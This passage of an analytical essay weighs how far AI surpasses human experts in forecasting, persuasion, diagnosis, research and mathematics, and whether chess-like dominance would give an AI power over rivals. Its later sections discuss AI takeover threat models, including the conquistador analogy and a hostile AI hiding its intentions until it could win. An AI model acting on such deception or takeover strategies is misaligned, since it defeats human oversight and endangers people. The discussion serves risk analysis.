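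Nobody could have made those forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments used the weather that came later. The result suggests that better measurements could extend the limit, but it is unclear by how much. Some of the adjustments seem to have compensated for faults in GraphCast itself, since the same starting conditions reduced the errors of another AI model by at most 21%.

Researchers can measure the limit directly if they can replay events. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, play on from it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. This gives them p in the formula above, so they can calculate the irreducible error and how far a forecaster is from it. They chose the game mainly to test forecasts about the effects of a decision. It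 is much simpler than real politics.

### A plateau or a continued rise

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in general, but wrote in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of their prediction about forecasting. He proposed using that prediction as a test. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then plateaus, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If it goes on to far surpass them, people should expect the same in other skills. Alexander thought the answer would start to become clear within a year and should be decisive after two.

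The near-ties on ForecastBench and FutureEval don't favour either side, because an AI forecaster would draw level with people whether it was going to pass them or was approaching a ceiling at the human level. The results do refute the view that AI would stay well below top human forecasters. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with top forecasters on social and political questions, but changed his mind a year later.

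The change between the last two FutureEval seasons is too small to tell the views apart. Alexander gives the bots' trend on Metaculus as 0.9 points a month, on a scale roughly comparable to the scores in the table above. If that trend had continued, the bots would have gained 3.6 points over the four months between the seasons. If they had plateaued, they would have gained none. They gained 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 3.6, which is consistent with both. From the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, they had gained about 2 points a month. At that pace they would have gained 8 more by summer, which is barely consistent with the data. The bots may have slowed down, but two seasons are too few to show it.

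At 0.9 points a month, the bots would be more than 10 points ahead by summer 2027. The last season's margin of error was about 6 points, so another season that noisy would be enough to detect a lead of that size.

A plateau would be harder to interpret than a continued rise. The leading bots use language models from a few companies, read the same news and can often see the same market prices, so they might level off together well below the real limit. Forecasts about AI show that people and AI can be equally good and still have plenty of room to improve. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, during the year. AI experts were already making better forecasts about AI than superforecasters were.

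The choice of questions could also hide a real improvement. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 3% and correct, even a perfect forecaster can't improve on it. A much better forecaster might therefore have only a slightly better average score. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the market price was closest to 50%, so a contest limited to uncertain questions would test headroom better.

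The disagreement is partly about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people's slowness rarely matters outside tasks like chess. De Neufville thinks it matters a great deal in forecasting, because people often rely on judgment when a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Like the analyst who gets the polls in the earlier example, the forecaster then has more information, so the irreducible error falls.

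De Neufville also points to flaws in AI forecasters that look fixable. For example, the forecasters can't open some web pages and are sometimes overconfident. Fixing these flaws should improve their scores, unless the pages they can't open contain little that matters. The extra research would probably help most on obscure questions that few people have researched, and least on a major election that thousands of people already follow.

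People can use the same tools, and top forecasters already use AI to find information, so the professionals' ties with the bots may partly reflect AI's help. Forecasters who can also see the AI's final answer can always copy it, as players in the freestyle chess tournaments could follow an engine. Narayanan and Kapoor allow people only "simple automated tools", so a fair test of their prediction would have to limit how much AI the human team can use.

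## Persuasion, diagnosis and research: other direct measurements

Besides their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Most persuasion experiments don't test this, because they measure changes of opinion, and people can usually change an opinion without giving anything up.

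### Persuasion with and without a cost

The essay's example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which language models tried to persuade volunteers. In some tests, the researchers only asked people after a conversation whether they believed a claim. In others, people could lose a little, for instance by giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without being pressed.

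Much larger experiments have since measured political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. A model trained with ten times as much computing moved people's views by about 1.6 percentage points more. At that rate, gaining ten points from scale alone would take nearly two million times as much computing. Other changes did more. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false than in other models' replies.

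Model size had mattered even less in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which about 26,000 Americans each read a single message. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of that advantage came from staying on topic and writing coherently, which the best models already did nearly every time.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Participants took a quiz, earning more for correct answers, while chatting with either a person or the model. Some persuaders had to argue for the correct answer and others for a wrong one. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded.

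| Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose it after talking to Claude | After talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong | 46% | 35% |

This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people who accepted a wrong answer lost money. But they lost very little, and they thought the answer they chose would earn them money. They were deceived about a fact, which is different from being persuaded to do something they could see was bad for them. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no training. A proper test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or negotiators, with enough at stake for participants to resist. None of these experiments did that, and ethics committees would rightly limit how much participants could lose.

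Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how much to allow for people's limited patience, and the answer could decide whether the prediction comes true. Suppose a human con artist and an AI are equally persuasive in any single conversation, and each deceives 2% of the people they talk to. The con artist talks to 50 people a day and deceives one, while the AI talks to 50,000 and deceives a thousand.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

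The measured gap is much larger in medical diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whereas generalist physicians with reference materials averaged 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

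An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The doctor or AI first sees a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case record supplies the answers. If the record doesn't include a requested test, the model generates a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal which tests mattered. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as correct.

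MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one picks the tests that would best distinguish them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model working alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The five-doctor version asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

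Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model, though. In the 2025 version, o3 alone scored 78.6%, and the panel raised this to 81.9% while cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that stronger base models also account for much of the improvement in the *Science* study, where the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

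Some of the doctors' deficit came from a lack of information rather than poor reasoning. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they scored 22% on the difficult cases without textbooks or online references. References therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The comparison also left out the specialists to whom a generalist would normally send such patients. A language model comes much closer than any single doctor to knowing every branch of medicine in depth.

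Doctors who could examine the patient and consult specialists made every diagnosis in the answer key, so a perfect score would only match what they had already worked out. The study shows a lot of room to improve on a lone generalist, but it can't show how much room there is to improve on a good hospital.

### What the simulation leaves out

Every patient in the difficult set was seriously ill with something unusual. Microsoft acknowledges in the 2025 version that its cases included no healthy people, so it couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Suppose ten out of 1,000 people who see a doctor have a serious disease. A system that recognises 80% of such cases finds eight. If it also wrongly suspects a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it sends about 50 healthy people for further tests.

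The summaries may contain hints too. One describes a man in Argentina with fever, low oxygen and shadows on his lungs, and adds that red cells made up 56.9% of his blood. Whoever included that figure knew the diagnosis. Doctors in the study saw the same summary, but a reader familiar with thousands of published cases may be better at picking up such clues. In a clinic, nobody has picked out the important facts beforehand.

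Narayanan and Kapoor describe a medical tool that failed for a related reason. The software company Epic built a program to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

In a study using real emergency records, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This 12-point lead is smaller than MAI-DxO's 33-point lead on its emergency cases. The realism of the records may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and graded answers differently. The AI saw only text, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors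 at diagnosing* (2026), while doctors at work also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

*Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study by Anriot and colleagues in which a recent AI model diagnosed skin cancer better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. If the researchers had tested only the less experienced group, AI would again have appeared to outperform clinicians. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO only with generalists, so its result doesn't show how the system compares with specialists.

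A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it improves the treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, instead of simulated ones, will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them separately. The simulations published so far provide no data on health outcomes.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests skill at AI research, giving human experts and AI models numerical scores on the same tasks. It measures how well they choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste. Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended research problem. The person or model designs experiments, and the same AI programmer runs them for everyone and reports the results, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip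 widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. There were only eight tasks, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

The baseline is the best human attempt on each task. Twenty-four experts took part, but some tasks had only two, so on average Opus 5.5 had to beat the best of about three people. If experts' skill follows a normal curve, the best of three is typically 0.8 standard deviations above average and the best of 24 is 1.9 above, so the baseline would have been considerably higher if all 24 had attempted every task.

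The leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, or sixteenfold a year, as measured by computing saved. But when measured by the final score, their performance doubles only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8-fold a year, and that trend has not sped up.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each doubling of computing adds five points to a researcher's score. A researcher who beats an expert by six points on the same budget has done as well as the expert would with 2^(6/5), or about 2.3, times the computing. If the scores flatten out and a doubling adds only two points, the same six-point lead is equivalent to 2^(6/2), or eight, times the computing. When extra experiments add little, a small gain in score is equivalent to a lot of computing. As with the Elo scale in Felten's argument about self-improvement, the unit largely determines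 whether progress looks steady or explosive.

The efficiency figure is more useful for a company with a fixed number of chips, because experiments use scarce computing power. But TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which is also part of research taste.

### Physics and mathematics

In theoretical physics, the leading models now get almost the maximum score on the available tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave AI agents unpublished, research-level problems and the tools a physicist would have, and graded only the final answers. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. It estimates that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes,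 which the model had found.

With a score that close to 100%, the test can no longer measure how good the model is, just as a string of wins against people can't establish a chess engine's rating. The model's advantage over people is in time and money, since an expert would presumably also get most of these answers right eventually. Chandra and colleagues keep the problems that agents can already solve, so the set isn't selected to be hard for AI.

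Grading only final answers can also miss bad reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. The strongest scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached the right answer through steps that did not justify it. *PHYRD* (2026) likewise argues that numerical agreement can't show that a derivation is valid. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the physical conditions. The remaining failures on these problems include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as algebra errors.

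In mathematics, a computer can check a whole argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to judge whether the argument was persuasive or its source trustworthy. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

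The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest evidence in any open domain that there is room above the best human performance, because generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to find one. No person had the answer beforehand, whereas in medicine doctors supplied the answer key. The proof doesn't measure how much better AI is, because a single success gives no rate. The work was also shared between human and AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof does show that a mathematician working with AI can get much further than mathematicians had got without it.

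### Judging research proposals

AI does worst in a test where nobody can look up the right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and experienced researchers score them, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They then kept 92 pairs where the researchers had a strong preference. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

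*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun with three newer models. Two scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models' lower scores don't show that they are worse. The gap between the models' scores and the human figure is too large to be luck.

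These models are excellent at designing experiments for TasteVal and solving physics problems, so their failure on TASTE is striking. They may judge proposals badly, but a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Manheim made the same point about grandmasters who graded chess programs by their moves. Carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing what they achieved would settle the matter, but it would take months of work for each pair. Until someone does this, TASTE can show that a model falls short of human agreement but not that it surpasses human judgment.

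### Does the advantage follow the kind of task?

Studies of human experts found that skill develops where the environment is regular and feedback is quick. The table compares these fields on similar features.

| Field | Can anyone check the answer? | Feedback in normal work | Role of chance | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, by machine | Minutes, once the proof is in Lean | None | A proof that people had sought since 1859 |
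| Physics calculations | Mostly, from the final answer | Hours or days | None | 49 of 50 correct, far faster than an expert |
| AI experiments | Yes, from a score | Hours or days | Some | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts |
| Diagnosis | Usually, after more tests | Days to years, and sometimes never | Moderate | 83% against 36%, but behind experts on skin cancer |
| Political and economic forecasts | Yes, once the event happens | Weeks to years | Large | About level with the best people |
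| Persuasion | Yes, by asking or watching people | Minutes for an opinion, longer for actions | Large | 46% against 35% when arguing for wrong answers |
| Research proposals | Only by doing the research | Months or years | Large | 60% agreement against 77% for people |

The advantage is generally largest at the top, where answers are easy to check and chance matters little. A plausible reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, much as engines learn by playing themselves, but they can't do that with research proposals.

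Persuasion fits the pattern less well. A persuader finds out within minutes whether an argument worked, and developers can train models on the results, yet the models' advantage over ordinary people was modest. Listeners have their own reasons for their views, which may limit what any argument can achieve. Diagnosis is an exception in the other direction, because AI did very well even though doctors often get slow and incomplete feedback. The most likely explanation is that AI has broader knowledge. A generalist facing a rare disease is limited less by speed, the human limitation that Narayanan and Kapoor stress, than by how much one person can learn and remember.

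Part of the pattern also comes from how researchers measure. If answers can be checked only by asking experts, no study can find AI ahead of those experts, however good the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmark tasks that are easier to measure also tend to be less like the complicated work that professionals do. Their example is GPT-4's very good result on the bar exam, which did not show that it could practise law. The results at the top of the table may therefore overstate AI's advantage in a whole profession, and those at the bottom may fail to show an advantage that exists.

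The sizes of the advantages can't be ranked directly. MAI-DxO and Opus 5.5 both come out at 2.3 times the human result (83.2 / 36.1), but the MAI-DxO figure compares correct diagnoses and the Opus 5.5 figure compares computing used. The diagnosis figure also depends on how it is expressed.

| MAI-DxO compared with physicians | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of correct diagnoses | 2.3 | 1.7 |
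| Ratio of physicians' errors to the system's | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Ratio of the odds of being right | 8.8 | 4.6 |

Converting every result to odds would not solve the problem. Claude's advantage when arguing for wrong quiz answers is an odds ratio of only about 1.6, but tasks that involve more chance produce smaller ratios for the same difference in skill, just as luck shrinks gaps in Elo ratings. The human opponents also differed. Claude faced untrained persuaders, MAI-DxO faced generalists, and Opus 5.5 faced the best attempts by experts.

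## From better decisions to power over rivals

Diagnosing more patients correctly or choosing better experiments does not by itself give anyone power over a rival, and we can't learn from chess how often it would. Whether chess engines' dominance carries over to real-world conflicts depends on how closely those conflicts resemble a game.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Robert Miles compares humanity facing an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The comparison rests on the claim, quoted by titotal, that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". On this view, asking exactly how an AI would win is like the amateur asking which move will beat him, which nobody can tell him even though he will lose.

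Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, apply the same idea to a conflict between people and superintelligence. They expect AI to win as easily as engines beat chess champions, in a conflict that would not be "close or even especially interesting". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes this as an "easy call". Although the future of AI is generally hard to foresee, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to foresee that people would lose control of superhuman AI.

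Failing to imagine how an AI would win is indeed not evidence that it can't. But the amateur has good reasons to expect to lose to a grandmaster. Grandmasters have beaten amateurs in countless games, and both players start with the same pieces. We have no such record of conflicts with superintelligence, and the two sides would not start out equal. If a "superior opponent" just means whichever side is more likely to win from its actual position, Miles's statement is true by definition, but we would still need to show that a more intelligent AI would be superior in that sense.

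titotal's reply is that an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's militaries while still relying on people for electricity and computers. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might then defeat a more intelligent one, because it would have more resources behind it.

Later handicap matches showed that engines trained for the purpose can overcome much larger handicaps than Stockfish could. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* had also underestimated how well an engine could play at a handicap. It valued a pawn at about 200 rating points and concluded that AlphaZero without its queen would play at around 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably crush it. By the end of 2024, Leela was playing at between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess without its queen. Lichess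 ratings run higher than official ones, but the estimate was probably still several hundred points too low.

Some gap in resources is too large for any skill to overcome, but the matches give reason to doubt estimates of its size. People who knew chess well misjudged it even though they had rating lists and standard piece values, and no such figures exist for a conflict with an AI. titotal accepts that people would need far more than the 30% advantage in material that an extra queen gives, since generals have often won battles against larger armies.

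Readers of titotal's post raised a different objection. An AI that could foresee losing an open fight would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, and detecting deception is itself a contest of skill. People might then lose their initial advantage before they knew they were in a conflict.

### Long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with the planning that a takeover would require. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that people can judge on its own merits, from long-term AI, which pursues a strategy over years. A bridge design is short-term work because engineers can test it before anyone builds the bridge. A plan to raise a company's value over the next decade is long-term, since nobody can be confident it is good until the company has carried it out.

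Their argument has three steps:

1. People will have short-term AI to help them, so a hostile long-term AI would have to beat people who use such tools.
2. As forecasts reach further ahead, sophisticated methods lose their advantage over simple rules of thumb, as they do in weather forecasting.
3. Long-term strategy depends on such forecasts, so a long-term AI would gain little from its superior ability to process information.

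Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both firms benefit from AI engineering, so they differ only in the quality of their leadership, and there they expect an AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most. They also doubt that a board would accept one. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. An AI chief executive might have a strategy that nobody could explain without working through a vast tree of moves and replies, so the board would have to trust it blindly.

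As evidence that leadership depends less on intelligence than other professions do, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Test score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
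| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |

The heads of large companies score below doctors but earn three times as much. However, chief executives' scores rise with company size, which suggests that intelligence is of some use in the job. The figures also show only who becomes a chief executive, not how much better a company would do under a cleverer one. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies might benefit from cleverer leaders, but think it unlikely because companies that pay so much could already hire them. Even so, the data can't show how well a company would do under a leader far more capable than any candidate.

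The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a good long-term strategy needs good long-term forecasts. A chess engine rarely calculates to the end of the game. It searches some moves ahead, picks a move, and searches again after the reply. A firm could likewise plan one month at a time and still pull ahead of its rivals over ten years, as long as its decisions each month were slightly better than theirs and the gains lasted.

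Barak and Edelman could answer that an engine has a reliable estimate of who is ahead after each move, whereas a firm often doesn't know whether it made the right decision. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether progress towards a distant goal can be judged along the way. A firm can judge its progress to some extent by its profits and market share, but a government trying to keep a country at peace for a generation has much less evidence of whether it is succeeding.

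### People equipped with AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. By that standard, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it. They therefore think the way to prevent a loss of control is to stop capable systems from acquiring power.

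*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is "approximately true by construction". If the comparison is always with people using AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. The essay accepts that the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, but notes that they can hire intelligent people, such as physicists. An AI with money could also hire people and other AIs.

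Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because much of it is classified and they think it needs separate treatment. Excluding it is reasonable for an essay on economic and social effects, but leaves out the most direct route to a decisive strategic advantage.

### The record of human–engine teams

Chess offers about twenty years of evidence on what people add to a stronger machine. In the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, teams of people and engines consistently came first, even though engines alone were already stronger than any person. The people on the winning teams didn't need to be famous players. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, an outsider won one of these events after three grandmasters with computer help had knocked out the other contenders.

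Regan's earlier estimate from the finalists' moves put the teams ahead of the engines. The results of his newer study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, are less clear. Of the 100 performances that best matched the moves of a later engine, 85 came from freestyle tournaments. But when Regan ranked performances by average error instead, the teams were slightly behind engines playing alone in the same years.

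By 2014 the teams' lead was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that after 18 of 29 rounds the teams had won 24 games against unaided engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. Their score of 56% is equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. Two equal sides would produce a gap this large in either direction about 7% of the time over 96 games. The teams also had White slightly more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White.

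Nickel attributes the teams' success mostly to how they managed engines. People could compare several programs' recommendations, decide which lines to spend more time on and prepare openings that suited them. They also made mistakes that engines don't, such as entering the wrong move. One player missed a win because he trusted engines that evaluated the position as a draw.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of every world championship final.

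| World championship final | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|
| 1950–53 | 26% |
| 1978–84 | 43% |
| 2002–07 | 57% |
| 2010–15 | 82% |
| 2017–19 | 93% |
| 2020–22 | 88% |

The small fall in the last row is misleading because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner.

Jon Edwards won that final by winning two games, one of them because of a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes how he used to beat opponents who had engines by researching openings more thoroughly than they did. In one game he found a move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. He thinks people's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried this in the final, but his plan would have taken long enough for his opponent to claim a draw under the fifty-move rule.

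In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) used simulated teams to study why the human contribution disappears. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with a version of Leela. When the two programs suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. All the teams in the table played against the same weakened version of Stockfish.

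| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone, at about Maia's strength | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 48–50% |
| Team with a manager trained to recognise when each partner does better | 54% |
| Team with a manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 80% |

The last manager is unrealistic because it needed a complete model of the opponent. Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. The realistic managers still helped a little when the gap between the partners was small, but in more unequal teams they did no better than Leela alone. The unrealistic manager still found useful moves from Maia, though it chose them sparingly. Maia could therefore still improve the team's play, but the realistic managers couldn't identify when to use its moves.

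Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, but even correspondence players, who have plenty of time, now almost never find wins that their opponents' engines miss.

The record also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A correspondence player with a good engine rarely loses to another player with one, so people with AI can compete as long as their AI is about as good as their opponent's. Chess players give up nothing by deferring to the engine, because its only objective is to win the game for them. A government that deferred to an AI in the same way would be safe only if the AI was pursuing the government's goals. Equal access to AI protects people from rivals who use it, but not from a fault shared by their own systems.

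### How the world differs from a closed game

Some features of the world that chess lacks help the more skilled side, and others help its rivals.

| Difference from chess | Side it mainly favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New options and technology | More skilled | It can use methods that its rivals don't know exist |
| Secrecy and choice of timing | More skilled, unless others detect it | It can wait until it is ready |
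| Coalitions | Less skilled, if they hold together | Allies bring resources of their own |
| Need for physical experiments | Less skilled | Better thinking can't make a test finish sooner |
| Slow feedback | Less skilled | Both sides learn late which decisions were good |
| Gains that can be reinvested | Whoever leads early | A small lead can grow |
| Rivals who copy | Less skilled | Copying is usually easier than discovering |
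| Outcomes other than winning or losing | Mostly less skilled | A weaker party can make a deal or deter an attack |

AlphaZero found few new options in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries, and predicts that a superintelligence would likewise improve on familiar inventions. A reader replied that the advantage of superhuman play seems to grow with the number of possible strategies. It is absent in noughts and crosses, noticeable in chess and greater in Go, so it might be far greater in the real world. Three games are weak evidence for this extrapolation, but it is hard to see why the trend would reverse in a domain where one side can invent new tools.

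Coalitions are weak in chess because extra players add advice but no pieces. Michigan Public (2025) reports that about 143,000 people played together against Magnus Carlsen over six and a half weeks and drew. That was a good result for a team of mostly much weaker players, but it was only one game. A coalition of countries would also have more soldiers, money and factories than any one member. The more skilled side can respond by dividing its opponents, which is why titotal counts betrayal among the things that favour intelligence.

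Experiments slow down even a very capable designer. The same forum post gives the example of asking a superintelligence for a fusion power plant. The superintelligence would probably start from known designs and run better simulations than people can, but it would still have to build prototypes to find out where the simulations were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned from its own games within hours, with self-driving cars, which also learned from experience but took over two decades to improve because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. A party with more laboratories may therefore keep up with a cleverer rival.

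Barak and Edelman explain why slow feedback also makes training harder. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, and the AI learns only whether the whole plan succeeded. About 37% of plans with 100 steps would reach the end, but only one in 23,000 plans with 1,000 steps would. A program can restart a chess game from any position and try another move, but nobody can rerun a merger or a war. This is an argument against training directly on long plans, but an AI trained on short tasks might still learn skills it could combine to do long ones.

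A losing chess player can't hurt the winner, but a weaker country can deter an attack by threatening to do so much damage that the attack isn't worth it, as nuclear powers do. Barak and Edelman list deterrence alongside prevention and alignment as a defence against harmful AI. Deterrence works only on an opponent that has something to lose and that the weaker side can find.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

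In an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a party can prevail without more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital had fallen by August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized many of the main ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years.

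Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He suggests the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest and the people they attacked did not. An AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to take over the world in favourable circumstances.

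One objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca before Pizarro arrived. The role of disease in Mexico is less clear. In reply to a reader, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success at all. But Afonso had superior ships and more help from home, and he wanted to control ports rather than whole empires, so his case is weaker evidence for a total takeover.

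Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 1% of his army was Spanish. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The two armies in the deciding battle were therefore similar in size, and one could describe the war as a revolt against Aztec rule that the Spanish joined and later exploited.

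Kokotajlo counts the alliances as a sign of diplomatic skill, and to some extent they were, but the Spanish also needed a large population that already resented the Aztecs. He asks why no local ruler managed to exploit the divisions among the Spanish, who fought each other during both American conquests, and he thinks cunning is only part of the answer.

Skill is also hard to separate from equipment. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced horses, steel armour or guns. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that armour had mattered most in Mexico, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave this ranking only a 20% chance of being right. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read history books on the subject and had not changed his overall opinion.

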